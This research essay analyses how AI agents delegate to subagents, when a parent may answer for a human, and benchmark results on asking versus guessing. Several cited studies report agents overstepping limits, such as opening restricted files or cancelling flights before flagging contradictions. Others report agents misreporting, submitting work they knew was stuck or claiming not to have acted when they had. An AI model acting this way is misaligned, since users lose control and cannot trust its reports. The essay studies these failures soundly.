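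Part of the trouble came from the briefs, where orchestrators often added details that the user had not given, such as a work's author or medium (book, film or song). GPT-5 with forced delegation specified the medium for up to 98% of the older books. Such details were often right for books the model knew, and could help the subagent find the correct work, but they were mostly wrong for new books. The next table shows how often the medium was correct when a model added it to its first brief or, for a single agent, its first search.

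| Model | Forced delegation, older books | Forced delegation, new books | Single agent, older books | Single agent, new books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 6% | 91% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 21% | 58% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69% | 22% | 82% | No figure |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 0% | 99% | 0% |

Some of the percentages may rest on few examples, because the study scored only 100 new books and the percentages count only the cases in which a model added the medium. Every author that an orchestrator added for a new book was wrong, though GPT-5 added authors much less often when it did not know the book.

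One of the new books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 mistook it for a song and told its subagent to find the release year of "The Night We Met" by the band Lord Huron. The subagent gave the song's correct release year, 2015, which was wrong for the user's question. In another case, GPT-5 asked for the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*. Its subagent came across the 2026 novel of that name three times while searching but still guessed 1913, and GPT-5 accepted the guess.

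A subagent that found a novel when its brief mentioned a film had good reason to ask the orchestrator about it, but the study gave subagents no way to ask questions. It is unclear how GPT-5, the orchestrator, would have replied. It had supplied the word "film" itself and might have repeated it. But each request in this set listed five titles, all of them books, and the subagent normally saw only one. GPT-5 might have corrected its mistake if it had looked at the list again. In this case, the parent had useful information that it neither included in the brief nor used when writing it.

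Subagents' reports to the orchestrator also left out information. When a website refused access to a page, single agents answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single agent could see which page had failed and try another, whereas an orchestrator saw only what its subagent reported. The affected items may have differed between setups, so the lost error messages may not explain the whole gap.

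The researchers then told subagents to report pages they could not open. On recent growth rates, this raised GPT-5's accuracy under forced delegation from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the single agent's 0.89, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 0.73 to 0.64. This simple form of added communication between parent and subagent therefore did not reliably improve accuracy.

The study is limited evidence about asking a parent. It covers factual search, where a correct answer exists on the web, and its items did not depend on one another. All four models date from 2025. The study used only one level of delegation, so the results don't show how errors compound over many steps. Subagents could not ask the parent questions in any condition, so the study didn't measure how often a parent would have given a useful answer.

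Better briefs may prevent some of the failures in the study. Lan and colleagues required the main agent to explain why each subtask mattered, what it had already established, what remained uncertain and which approaches it had ruled out. They then trained a model on successful examples. The trained model scored 68.1% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, compared with 43.4% for the base model with no context management. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of fuller briefs from those of training and delegation, and the best earlier model of similar size had already reached 67.9%. Still, a brief that marks what is uncertain gives the subagent a warning it didn't get from GPT-5's confident "song".

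### A parent that remembers the user

The information argument is weaker when the parent has worked with the same person for a long time. Its memory may include records that the human archived old supplier records last spring, or complained when someone deleted a file. If the parent can retrieve these memories, they are part of its context and its answer can draw on them. The inequality still holds, but the memories raise the limit on how much the answer can reveal about what the human wants.

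Developers do build such memories. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes an orchestrator for a mining operations centre that keeps a searchable long-term store of earlier interactions, which helps with shift handovers and builds up a collection of past cases. This is not evidence that the orchestrator can predict what an operator would want.

*Lost in Delegation* offers a rough comparison, though it concerns what models remember from training, not about a user. GPT-5 added the medium for both familiar and new books, but its additions were usually right for the familiar ones and usually wrong for the new ones. If memory of a person works similarly, a parent agent would answer well on matters like those it has seen before, and might answer just as readily on unfamiliar ones.

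To test this directly, researchers would collect questions that subagents have faced, have the parent predict the human's answers with and without its memory, and compare the predictions with what the human said. They would need to include some requests unlike anything in the memory, to see whether the parent recognises that it does not know. A parent that passed would have shown that it could predict the human's answers, but it might still not be entitled to give them.

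In the customer example, the orchestrator would normally hold this memory, and the data agent would have started with a fresh context. The subagent would benefit only if the data agent relayed its question or the developers let subagents search the memory directly. It might then find that the human had archived the supplier records, but the company never promised its suppliers that it would erase them.

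## Whether the parent agent is entitled to answer

Suppose the subagent's question reaches the orchestrator, which has worked for the same person for a year. The orchestrator has seen them approve many similar deletions and puts the chance that they would approve this one at 99%. It could reply "delete" within seconds, and the person would very probably have given the same answer.

But the company lets staff delete records only with this person's approval, and even a correct prediction is not an approval.

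Asking the human is worthwhile even when the orchestrator's prediction is very likely to be right, because the human could do more than say yes. On hearing that the list has 400 names, they might exempt a customer who is about to return, or ask the agents to wait until the accounts department has saved the invoices. The company presumably also wants someone who can answer for each deletion, and the human can't explain a decision they never made. Finally, the 99% is the orchestrator's own estimate. If confidence were enough, an overconfident agent would have more authority than a careful one, and nobody else can check the estimate before the records are gone.

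People sometimes act on presumed consent. A neighbour who sees rain blowing through your open window may reach in and close it. The neighbour can't ask you in time, waiting would ruin the floor, and you can open the window again. The customer records are different because the human is available before Friday, the mailing can go out without the deletion, and the deletion is hard to reverse. The orchestrator can still use its prediction to prepare the list and the command, so that the human needs only a moment to decide.

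### What a parent can authorise

An agent doesn't need separate approval for every step. When the human asked for clean records, they implicitly agreed to merging duplicates. The agent can point to that request and explain how merging follows from it, whereas a prediction that the human would agree, like the orchestrator's 99% estimate, may rest on nothing they said about this task.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how a system should decide whether an agent may act for a person. It arranges the participants in five layers: the human, the organisation that runs the agent, the orchestrator, its subagents, and the tools they use. Legitimate authority starts with the human, and in a well-built system it can shrink but not grow as it passes down. The data agent therefore can't give its subagent a permission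 that the orchestrator never had.

Technical access doesn't change this. The subagent's database login may work for deletions because someone set it up for merging records, but Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold valid credentials and still lack authority for a particular request. They recommend checking authority each time an agent uses a tool, because no one can foresee every action when granting a broad permission at the start. They judge that few documented systems reliably trace each consequential action to a human, keep it within what that human delegated, and let the human contest it afterwards.

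The human's authority has limits too, since the organisation may prohibit something a user requests. If the person who asked for clean records works in marketing, and only the head of accounts may approve deletions, the agents could pass a question about deletion all the way up the chain to someone who isn't entitled to answer it.

The data agent is entitled to answer some questions. It chose the word "remove", so it is the best source on what the word meant. If it replies "I meant delete", that settles what the brief means, but the deletion is still unapproved. The data agent can also decide matters that the orchestrator left to it, such as whether to merge duplicates before or after correcting addresses.

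### Ambiguous instructions in the law of agency

Courts have long dealt with people who act for others on unclear instructions. The American Law Institute summarises the US case law in its Restatements of Agency, which courts often follow even though they are not statutes.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent has authority to do what the principal's words and conduct specify or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The scope of that authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the instructions and objectives. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning controls. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instructions in context. The test applies when the agent decides how to act, so an agent who has just learned that invoices depend on the old records must take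 that into account, even if the instruction seemed simple earlier.

Merging duplicates passes this test easily, but permission for permanent deletion is much harder to infer from a request about Friday's mailing. The Restatement's comments also treat serious legal consequences for the principal as a reason to doubt that the principal authorised an act.

The earlier *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) gives agents a reason to ask. An agent with no notice of the facts that make an instruction ambiguous has authority to follow a reasonable reading, even if the principal meant something else. But except in an emergency, an agent who should realise that the instruction is ambiguous has authority only for what the principal in fact intended, so it acts without authority if it guesses wrong. The subagent is in this second position, since it can see both readings and has plenty of time. And where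 a principal has expressly reserved a decision, as the company did with deletions, even a correct guess doesn't replace the approval.

Under the law, an agent may also appoint a subagent, but only with express or implied authority, and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. A human in the data agent's position who answered "delete" without authority would be liable for the loss. An AI agent can't pay damages, and the 2006 Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. So these rules don't bind the data agent directly, but they show how courts divide the risk of a misunderstanding between people.

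### Anthropic's rules for Claude

*Claude’s Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They are Anthropic, the *operators* who build products on Claude, and the users of those products.

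A person or program counts as an operator or a user because of its role in the conversation. A Claude orchestrator therefore acts as operator, user or both towards its Claude subagents. If the data agent is also Claude and tells its subagent to delete the records, the subagent would normally treat this as an instruction from a principal.

Messages going up the chain have less authority. Anthropic wants an orchestrator to treat its subagents' output, including any instructions in it, as information to evaluate. Suppose the subagent finds a note in the customer table and reports, "The account owner has approved deletion." The data agent then knows the note exists but still has to judge whether it is genuine and covers these records.

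An approval relayed down the chain needs similar care because the subagent can't see whether the human gave it. If the data agent tells its subagent "the human has approved it", the human may have approved the deletion, or an agent higher up may have predicted their answer and passed it on as fact. An agent relaying the approval can reduce this risk by passing on the human's exact reply and the question it answered. For example, a human who said yes to "May we tidy up the inactive customers?" didn't approve permanent deletion.

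Operators can let users change some of Claude's behaviour, but they can't give users more permissions than they have themselves. If the same limit holds between agents, the data agent, as an operator, can direct the subagent's work only within the authority it received.

When a request is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". Anthropic also considers excessive caution harmful, so Claude shouldn't assume that asking is always safe.

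### OpenAI's rules on scope

The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), has more detailed rules for agents. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added these rules on 12 September 2025 and compared them to the terms under which a consultant works for a client. They appear in the version of 27 October 2025. The notes on two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, list no change to them, though both updates included other small edits.

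Under these rules, an agent and its user share an understanding of the agent's *scope of autonomy*, which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. This understanding can be explicit or implicit. For example, a coding product may have a visible setting that lets the agent change code without asking.

OpenAI requires an agent to get approval from the "original user or developer" before going beyond its scope, and allows no exceptions, even when the action seems to be in the user's best interest. So even an orchestrator that is 99% sure the human would welcome the deletion must get that approval if deletion is outside its scope. A subagent may receive its brief in the same form as a user's message, but its parent is still not the original user.

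OpenAI's models may start subagents only if their instructions authorise it. They must then ensure that those subagents, and any further down, work under the same scope and obey later changes to it, including an order to stop. So the data agent can't widen the scope by delegating the work, and if the human withdraws permission for deletions on Wednesday, the subagent must stop deleting too.

Within the scope, an agent has more freedom to interpret. OpenAI wants its models to assume that users have the preferences of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid trivial questions. If a request is still unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask where appropriate. When it takes actions, it should lean towards caution and minimise the expected harm from irreversible mistakes.

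One of OpenAI's examples is close to the customer case. A user asks an assistant to clean up their email by unsubscribing from newsletters they don't read and deleting old promotional messages. In the response OpenAI recommends, the assistant offers to archive the messages so that the user can recover them, and waits for an answer. The human in the customer example never mentioned deletion, so the agents there have even more reason to check.

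Both companies warn that their models don't always follow these documents, so the rules are evidence of what the developers intend, not of how often agents comply.

### Why long chains need agents that object

Rules about authority do little if every agent carries out whatever its parent asks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, explains this problem using the *zone of indifference*, a concept from research on human organisations. A person who accepts someone's authority develops such a zone, a range of instructions that they carry out without thinking critically about them. The paper argues that in current AI systems, this zone covers nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction.

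A wide zone makes agents easy to direct, and in a short chain the human may soon notice a mistake. In a longer chain, each agent can alter the request slightly without any other agent objecting. In the customer example, "clean up" became "remove", though each instruction followed plausibly from the one before. If the subagent deletes 400 records, the agents will together have done something the human never asked for, even though each obeyed its parent.

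One of Anthropic's rules could widen the zone. It asks Claude to follow unusual instructions from an operator if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, as a new employee would, and to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. This makes sense when the operator is a business that knows its own reasons, but a subagent whose operator is another AI agent may assume its parent has a reason for the deletion when nobody had one.

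Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request that is "technically 'safe'" is ambiguous enough in context to justify challenging the parent or asking a human to verify it. They argue that an *authority gradient*, an aviation term for a gap in experience or rank that impedes communication, could prevent this in two ways. A parent may overestimate what its subagent knows and write a brief with too little detail. The subagent, trained to follow instructions and please people, may be reluctant to question that brief.

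They also propose *liability firebreaks* for long chains. At each one, an agent must either take full responsibility for everything that follows or stop and get renewed authority from the human. Irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, call for stricter firebreaks than reversible ones, such as flagging an entry. In the customer example, a firebreak before any deletion would let the subagent compile its list but stop it from running the command.

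It is unclear how an AI agent could choose the first option. When a chain crosses into another company's software, that company could accept liability by contract. But if the orchestrator, the data agent and the subagent are all copies of one model working for the same customer, none of them can compensate the human for a loss, so a promise to take responsibility gives the human no protection. For these agents, a firebreak amounts to a requirement to stop and ask.

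Tomašev and colleagues also recommend steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, but they warn that a steep gradient can keep subordinates from voicing concerns. A system could avoid this conflict by restricting what a subagent may do while making it easy for the subagent to object.

### Granting discretion in advance

One objection is that strict rules on authority would stop useful work. Cleaning the customer table involves hundreds of small choices, and the human delegated the job to avoid making them. OpenAI agrees that confirming every step is impractical, and warns that users who have to approve trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. If they approve without reading, the agents have formal permission for choices the human never considered.

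But a human can decide about a whole class of actions at once, before the work begins. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget, a 24-hour limit for making the reservations, and non-stop flights, none of which the user had mentioned. The user can approve or correct these in one reply, and the assistant can then choose flights and hotels on its own.

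For the customer records, a grant of this kind might look as follows.

| Decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Merge records with the same name, email address and street address | Any agent |
| Correct an address from the customer's latest order | Any agent, with a note in the final report |
| Move customers to an archive after two years without an order | The orchestrator, after checking for promises to erase records |
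| Delete a customer record | The human |

With this grant, the data agent can tell that it isn't entitled to answer "delete or archive?" and should relay the question. The orchestrator may choose the archive without interrupting anyone, as long as it makes the required check. It doesn't need to estimate how the human feels about archiving, because the human has already given it the choice. Whether an agent should still ask about a choice it is permitted to make depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

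The grant has to reach the agents that need it. OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a partly structured form, with fields for permitted tools, a time limit, a maximum cost and restrictions on particular tools. An orchestrator can copy this record into each brief unchanged, which is safer than summarising it because briefs easily lose details. The software can also enforce some fields, for instance by refusing a delete command that the human has not approved.

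This solves only part of the problem, because the human can't foresee every class of decision. Unlisted decisions need a default, such as taking no irreversible step without asking. The human must also avoid granting too much authority. An instruction such as "use your judgement about old customers" would mean the agents ask less often, but it would also leave them to decide exactly those matters the human had never considered.

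Even a good list helps only an agent that notices it has a choice to make.

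## How often agents guess, and what a wrong guess costs

Researchers give agents incomplete tasks to measure how often they notice a gap in their instructions and ask about it. In nearly all of these tests, a single agent can ask its user directly. Srivastava and colleagues instead had an orchestrator interview the user and then brief a coding subagent. A subagent deep in a chain usually has a harder time getting an answer than the agents described below.

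### How often agents ask

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Underspecificity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that six models almost never asked the user questions unless the prompt told them to. To build the test set, Ambig-SWE, they took 500 real problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, and had a language model shorten the descriptions until important details were missing. When the researchers required questions, a simulated user with the full description answered them, and performance rose by up to 74% over the runs without questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the score it got with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

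An agent that asks about every task would waste the user's time, so the researchers also mixed complete and shortened task descriptions and made questions optional. With strong encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 told the two kinds apart 89% of the time. Qwen 3 Coder, which is about as good at coding, never asked under any prompt and so scored 50%, which is chance level. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it doesn't measure whether agents notice a gap that appears later.

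For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks, half in coding and half in writing database queries, with three to five gaps in each. One task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit. Reviewers checked that an agent could neither find nor guess the missing details, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Agents could ask questions through a tool called ask_human, which gave a missing detail only when the question addressed one of the gaps.

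The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts and the percentage of gaps it resolved by asking.

| Model | Database: full information | Database: had to ask | Database: gaps resolved | Coding: full information | Coding: had to ask | Coding: gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86 | 5 | 14 | 67 | 2 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 17 | 23 | 67 | 1 | 27 |
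| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 35 | 59 | 85 | 5 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 39 | 61 | 69 | 9 | 35 |

The models could do the work but missed most of the gaps in the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fill these gaps with common patterns because they have learned general engineering practice so well. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The scores were low partly because the researchers kept only tasks that models nearly always failed without asking, whereas in ordinary work some guesses turn out to be right.

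The paired tasks of Liu and colleagues also penalise needless caution. The best of their 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The average score across all the models was 51% when a required detail was missing and 39% when the instruction allowed several actions, as "remove" does in the customer example. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

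Newer models do ask questions without encouragement, but not often. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested two DeepSeek V4 models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3, each in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model the context and tools to work as an agent. Each of the 48 tasks had one complete version and six unclear ones, and there were 20,160 runs in total. The task texts that the paper reproduces don't advise agents to ask questions, and agents asked in about 14% of the unclear runs.

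The harness affected this rate more than the model did. Agents asked in 27% of unclear runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 9% to 11% in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw. A developer therefore can't tell from the model alone how readily a subagent will ask.

None of these studies includes the newest models of autumn 2026. Those models did well in the tests by Zhao and colleagues when a search tool's count showed a second matching record, so they may notice some ambiguities more reliably. But an ambiguity is much easier to notice when a tool reports it than when it comes from a vague word in a brief.

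### How quickly an answer loses its value

A question helps only if the answer arrives early enough to change the work. In a May 2026 study, Gulati and colleagues measured how much the timing matters, using 84 incomplete tasks and more than 6,000 runs. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on tool use (MCP-Atlas), office work and code repair (SWE-Bench Pro). They tested DeepSeek V3.2 on tool use only.

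The agents in this experiment could not ask questions. The missing detail arrived partway through the task in a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The researchers counted how many actions each model needed for a task with full instructions, then sent the message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions from the start and with the detail missing throughout. Because the agents did not have to notice the gap, the results show the value of the answer separately from the agent's skill in asking for it.

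The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing piece | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
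| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. Most of the benefit of learning the goal was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. The tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so 10% may be a single action. Learning a missing input, such as the location of the data, helped until about halfway, though the gain at that point was only three percentage points. An agent can often find an input by exploring, so the user's answer helps less, but the agent's earlier work is also less likely to be wrong.

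Gulati and colleagues explain this pattern with a simple model of commitment. Let d be the kind of information that is missing, and let VOI_d(t) be the value of receiving it at time t, meaning how much it improves the agent's chance of success. Let C_d(t) be the share of work already committed to some assumption about d, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model sets an upper limit:

VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0) × (1 − C_d(t))

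Suppose an answer at the start would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points, roughly the gap for goals on MCP-Atlas. If half the work already depends on a guess, the answer can add at most 20 points. It may add less, since the agent must also reconcile the old work with the new information. In the experiment, a goal supplied halfway through added only four points. A goal shapes nearly every later action, so work based on a wrong goal builds up quickly, whereas a missing input affects only the steps that use it.

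The limit assumes that an agent cannot undo committed work. The paper defines C_d(t) as the share of the actions *so far* that depend on d. By that definition, one wrong first action would make the answer worthless, even with the rest of the task still ahead. The limit makes more sense if C_d(t) is a share of the whole task and counts only work that the agent can't easily redo.

According to the study's abstract, an answer of any kind that arrives after the midpoint of a task leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. Late inputs on MCP-Atlas fit this claim, but the code repair results do not. Code repair agents that learned of a constraint 90% of the way through still succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for agents that never learned of it. Late goals and inputs also helped on code repair. Code repair may be an exception because code is often easy to redo.

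The exact cut-off points are uncertain because each row of the table covers only 18 to 31 combinations of model and task. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found a statistically reliable benefit only for missing outcome-critical goals and constraints, and only up to 30% of the way through. The office tasks provide little evidence because agents seldom completed them even with full instructions.

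Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on office tasks in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These rates are probably higher than they would be if the models were left to ask on their own, because the prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it. GPT-5.2 and Claude asked their first question on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. If the pattern from MCP-Atlas also holds for office work, that would be late to ask about a missing goal.

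Asking more often did not lead to more success. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions, and Claude completed 11% while asking about a quarter as many questions. Claude may have asked better questions, or it may have been better at these tasks.

### Rules that nobody mentioned

An agent without a goal may get stuck and ask, but an agent that doesn't know about a rule can usually carry on because nothing looks wrong. Huang and colleagues scored these cases separately by checking whether the agent finished the work and whether it obeyed every rule in the complete version of the task, including rules it had not seen. With complete instructions, agents did both in 76.5% of runs. The table shows the percentages for the unclear versions.

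| What was unclear | Finished the work | Obeyed the rules | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

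When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. This 0% compliance rate overstates the agents' fault. In one task, the agent had to find three meeting times and draft an invitation. The complete instructions banned it from opening certain protected files. The version without constraints dropped the ban and told the agent to use any "readiness or validation material" that seemed useful. That instruction pointed the agent towards the protected files, so whoever wrote it could hardly blame the agent for following it.

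The tasks with ambiguous constraints are somewhat fairer evidence. The ambiguous version of the same meeting task still banned clearly secret material but described the protected files as part of the submission process. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents finished 72% of runs, finished within the rules in only 34%, and asked a question in 6%.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated how often the agents would have succeeded with answers. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. The estimated success rate was 36.6% when the goal was missing, up from 12.5%, but only 3.2% when constraints were missing, up from 0%, because so few agents had asked. A human who wants an agent to obey a rule therefore can't count on the agent to ask whether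 one exists. Both estimates assume that the user's reply restores everything the agent lacked, and neither accounts for rules the agent broke before asking.

### What a wrong guess costs

The least serious loss is *rework*, where someone notices the wrong guess and an agent redoes the affected part. Gulati and colleagues estimated rework by counting the actions before the user's message that did not occur in runs with full instructions. As the message moved from 10% to 90% of the way through a run, the share of such actions rose from 0% to 22% on the office tasks and from 38% to 53% on MCP-Atlas. These figures are upper limits, because some of the extra actions were exploration that helped the agent later.

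In one task, the user wanted data in a form suitable for a spreadsheet, but the models produced JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions. Repairs can also introduce new mistakes. In another task, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, and some made rounding errors when they converted the figures they had already written.

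In the customer example, the company might want to keep everyone who has ordered in the past three years, not two. If the human spots this on Wednesday, the subagent can rerun its query within minutes.

A wrong guess does more harm when nobody notices it. Liu and colleagues found that in 20% of runs on tasks where agents should have held back, the agent went ahead and gave the user a confident but wrong result. In another 18%, the agent left out the critical action but did not clearly refuse or ask, so the user might not have realised anything was unresolved.

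Checking the finished work may not reveal the problem. In one AM-Bench task, an agent writes a report about a website's access logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced twelve of these reports in two harnesses, half with complete instructions and half with ambiguous constraints, and all twelve were identical byte for byte. In some of these runs the agent had opened restricted files, including one with secret material, but a person who read only the reports could not have told which runs those were.

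The same could happen with the customer records. If the subagent archives records that the company had promised to erase, the customer table will look clean and the mailing will go out on time. The company may not find out until a former customer complains. By then, nobody may remember that an agent chose between two readings.

The third kind of loss is an *irreversible act*, which the human can't undo even if they notice it at once. In one task from Liu and colleagues, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where agents should have held back, the agent went ahead and then told the user it had not. This is rare but especially harmful, because the user has no reason to look for damage.

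Liu and colleagues found no clear sign that agents are more careful when an action changes something than when they only write a report. Agents correctly held back in 59% of the tasks that called for a change and in 62% of those that called only for information. Each model tried each task once, in a simulated environment, so the study doesn't rule out a small difference. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a subagent will hesitate before deleting records just because deletion is permanent.

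The kind of loss depends on the action and on when someone discovers the guess. A mistake in the mailing list found on Thursday means rework, but the emails can't be recalled once they go out on Friday.

### Late questions in a delegation chain

None of these studies measured how the timing of a question affects a delegation chain, but the single-agent results suggest that a subagent's question about the goal may come too late for the answer to help much, even if the subagent asks it immediately. An orchestrator often makes its plan first and starts subagents later, when much of the work already depends on that plan, so a subagent's first action may come halfway through the whole task.

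Suppose the orchestrator has spent Wednesday writing a mailing that thanks regular customers. On Thursday, the subagent discovers that most people in the table have ordered nothing for two years. Perhaps the human wanted the mailing to win these people back, in which case the agents should neither remove them nor thank them for their loyalty. The subagent is the first to see a reason to ask what the mailing is for, but the orchestrator has already written the text. While the question goes up through the data agent, the other agents may add more work to the wrong plan.

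The orchestrator might not prevent this by reading more carefully. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description and the ask_human tool for their database tasks, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database. Many gaps, like the one with the two Anna Bergs, may appear only when a subagent opens the data.

This inference applies mainly to questions about the goal. A question like "Delete or archive?" can come up just as late, but no work depends on the answer until the subagent runs its command, so an answer is equally useful at any point before then. A wrong guess does more damage when more work already rests on it and when no one can undo it.

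A chain might even make some rework easier. If the subagent has only compiled the wrong list, the data agent can discard that list and start a new subagent, leaving the corrected addresses and merged duplicates untouched. But this works only if no other agent has used the list.

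## How guesses add up to outcomes nobody chose

Whether to delete or archive is one of several gaps in the customer job. The agents also have to decide whether two similar names belong to one person, which of two addresses is current, and whether someone who ordered a lamp and returned it counts as having ordered. Even if every guess is sensible, the human can end up with a customer table that nobody wanted. How likely that is depends on how the guesses combine.

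### Twenty guesses in a row

Suppose the agents make twenty guesses between them. Each guess is right 95% of the time, and a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all twenty are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So nearly two jobs in three contain at least one choice the human would have rejected. The chance of a job with no such choice is 77% with five guesses and 8% with fifty.

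A flawless job is a strict standard, though. On average, one of the twenty guesses is wrong, and that error may affect only one street name.

Now suppose the guesses are correlated. Perhaps all twenty turn on whether the human wants a short mailing list or a full record of past business, and the agents share one view of this, which is right 95% of the time. Then either every guess is right or every guess is wrong, and the chance of a flawless job rises from 36% to 95%. But the average number of wrong guesses stays the same. If the guesses have error probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

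expected number of wrong guesses = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This holds whether or not the errors tend to occur together. In both cases here, the sum is 20 × 0.05 = 1.

Correlation changes how mistakes are spread over jobs. Five or more guesses are wrong in about one job in 400 if the guesses are independent, but all twenty are wrong in one job in 20 if they are perfectly correlated. Someone who wants as many flawless jobs as possible should prefer the correlated agents, while someone who mainly fears a ruined table might not.

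### Guesses by agents working side by side

Suppose the data agent splits the table between two subagents. One handles surnames from A to K and the other L to Z, and both briefs contain the word "remove". Each subagent independently archives with probability 0.7 and deletes with probability 0.3. The chance that they do the same thing is

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

In the other 42% of cases, one subagent archives the old records for its half of the alphabet and the other deletes them for its half. The human might have accepted either reading for the whole table, but nobody would choose this mixture. An accountant who finds old invoices for Anna Berg but none for Peter Olsen may conclude that Olsen never bought anything. With three subagents, the chance that all three agree falls to 37%.

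Copies of one model tend to guess alike, so two subagents that are copies probably agree more than 58% of the time. But if the human wants an archive, the two make 0.6 wrong guesses between them on average, whether they choose independently or always choose the same thing.

Most of the evidence on such conflicts comes from programming, where several agents change the same code. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) includes tasks with contradictory requirements. A single agent that handled all the requirements passed 98% of these tasks when it could also run the tests for the correct result. With the same tests, agents working in parallel passed 38% when each had only its own requirement and didn't know about the others. Performance recovered when the agents worked one after another, but that is impractical when hundreds of developers each start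 their own agents.

*CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of agents more than 600 tasks in which two new features could conflict. On average, the pairs succeeded 30% less often than one agent that built both features.

Researchers designed these tasks to produce conflicts, so the results don't show how common conflicts are in ordinary work. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, looked at 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used web framework. Combining the two changes caused a failure in only one of 834 runs. On tasks they built from Django's own code, the figure was 97%. They suggest that changes which have passed review may contain few unresolved conflicts. If so, the low figure is weak evidence about agents whose work nobody has reviewed yet.

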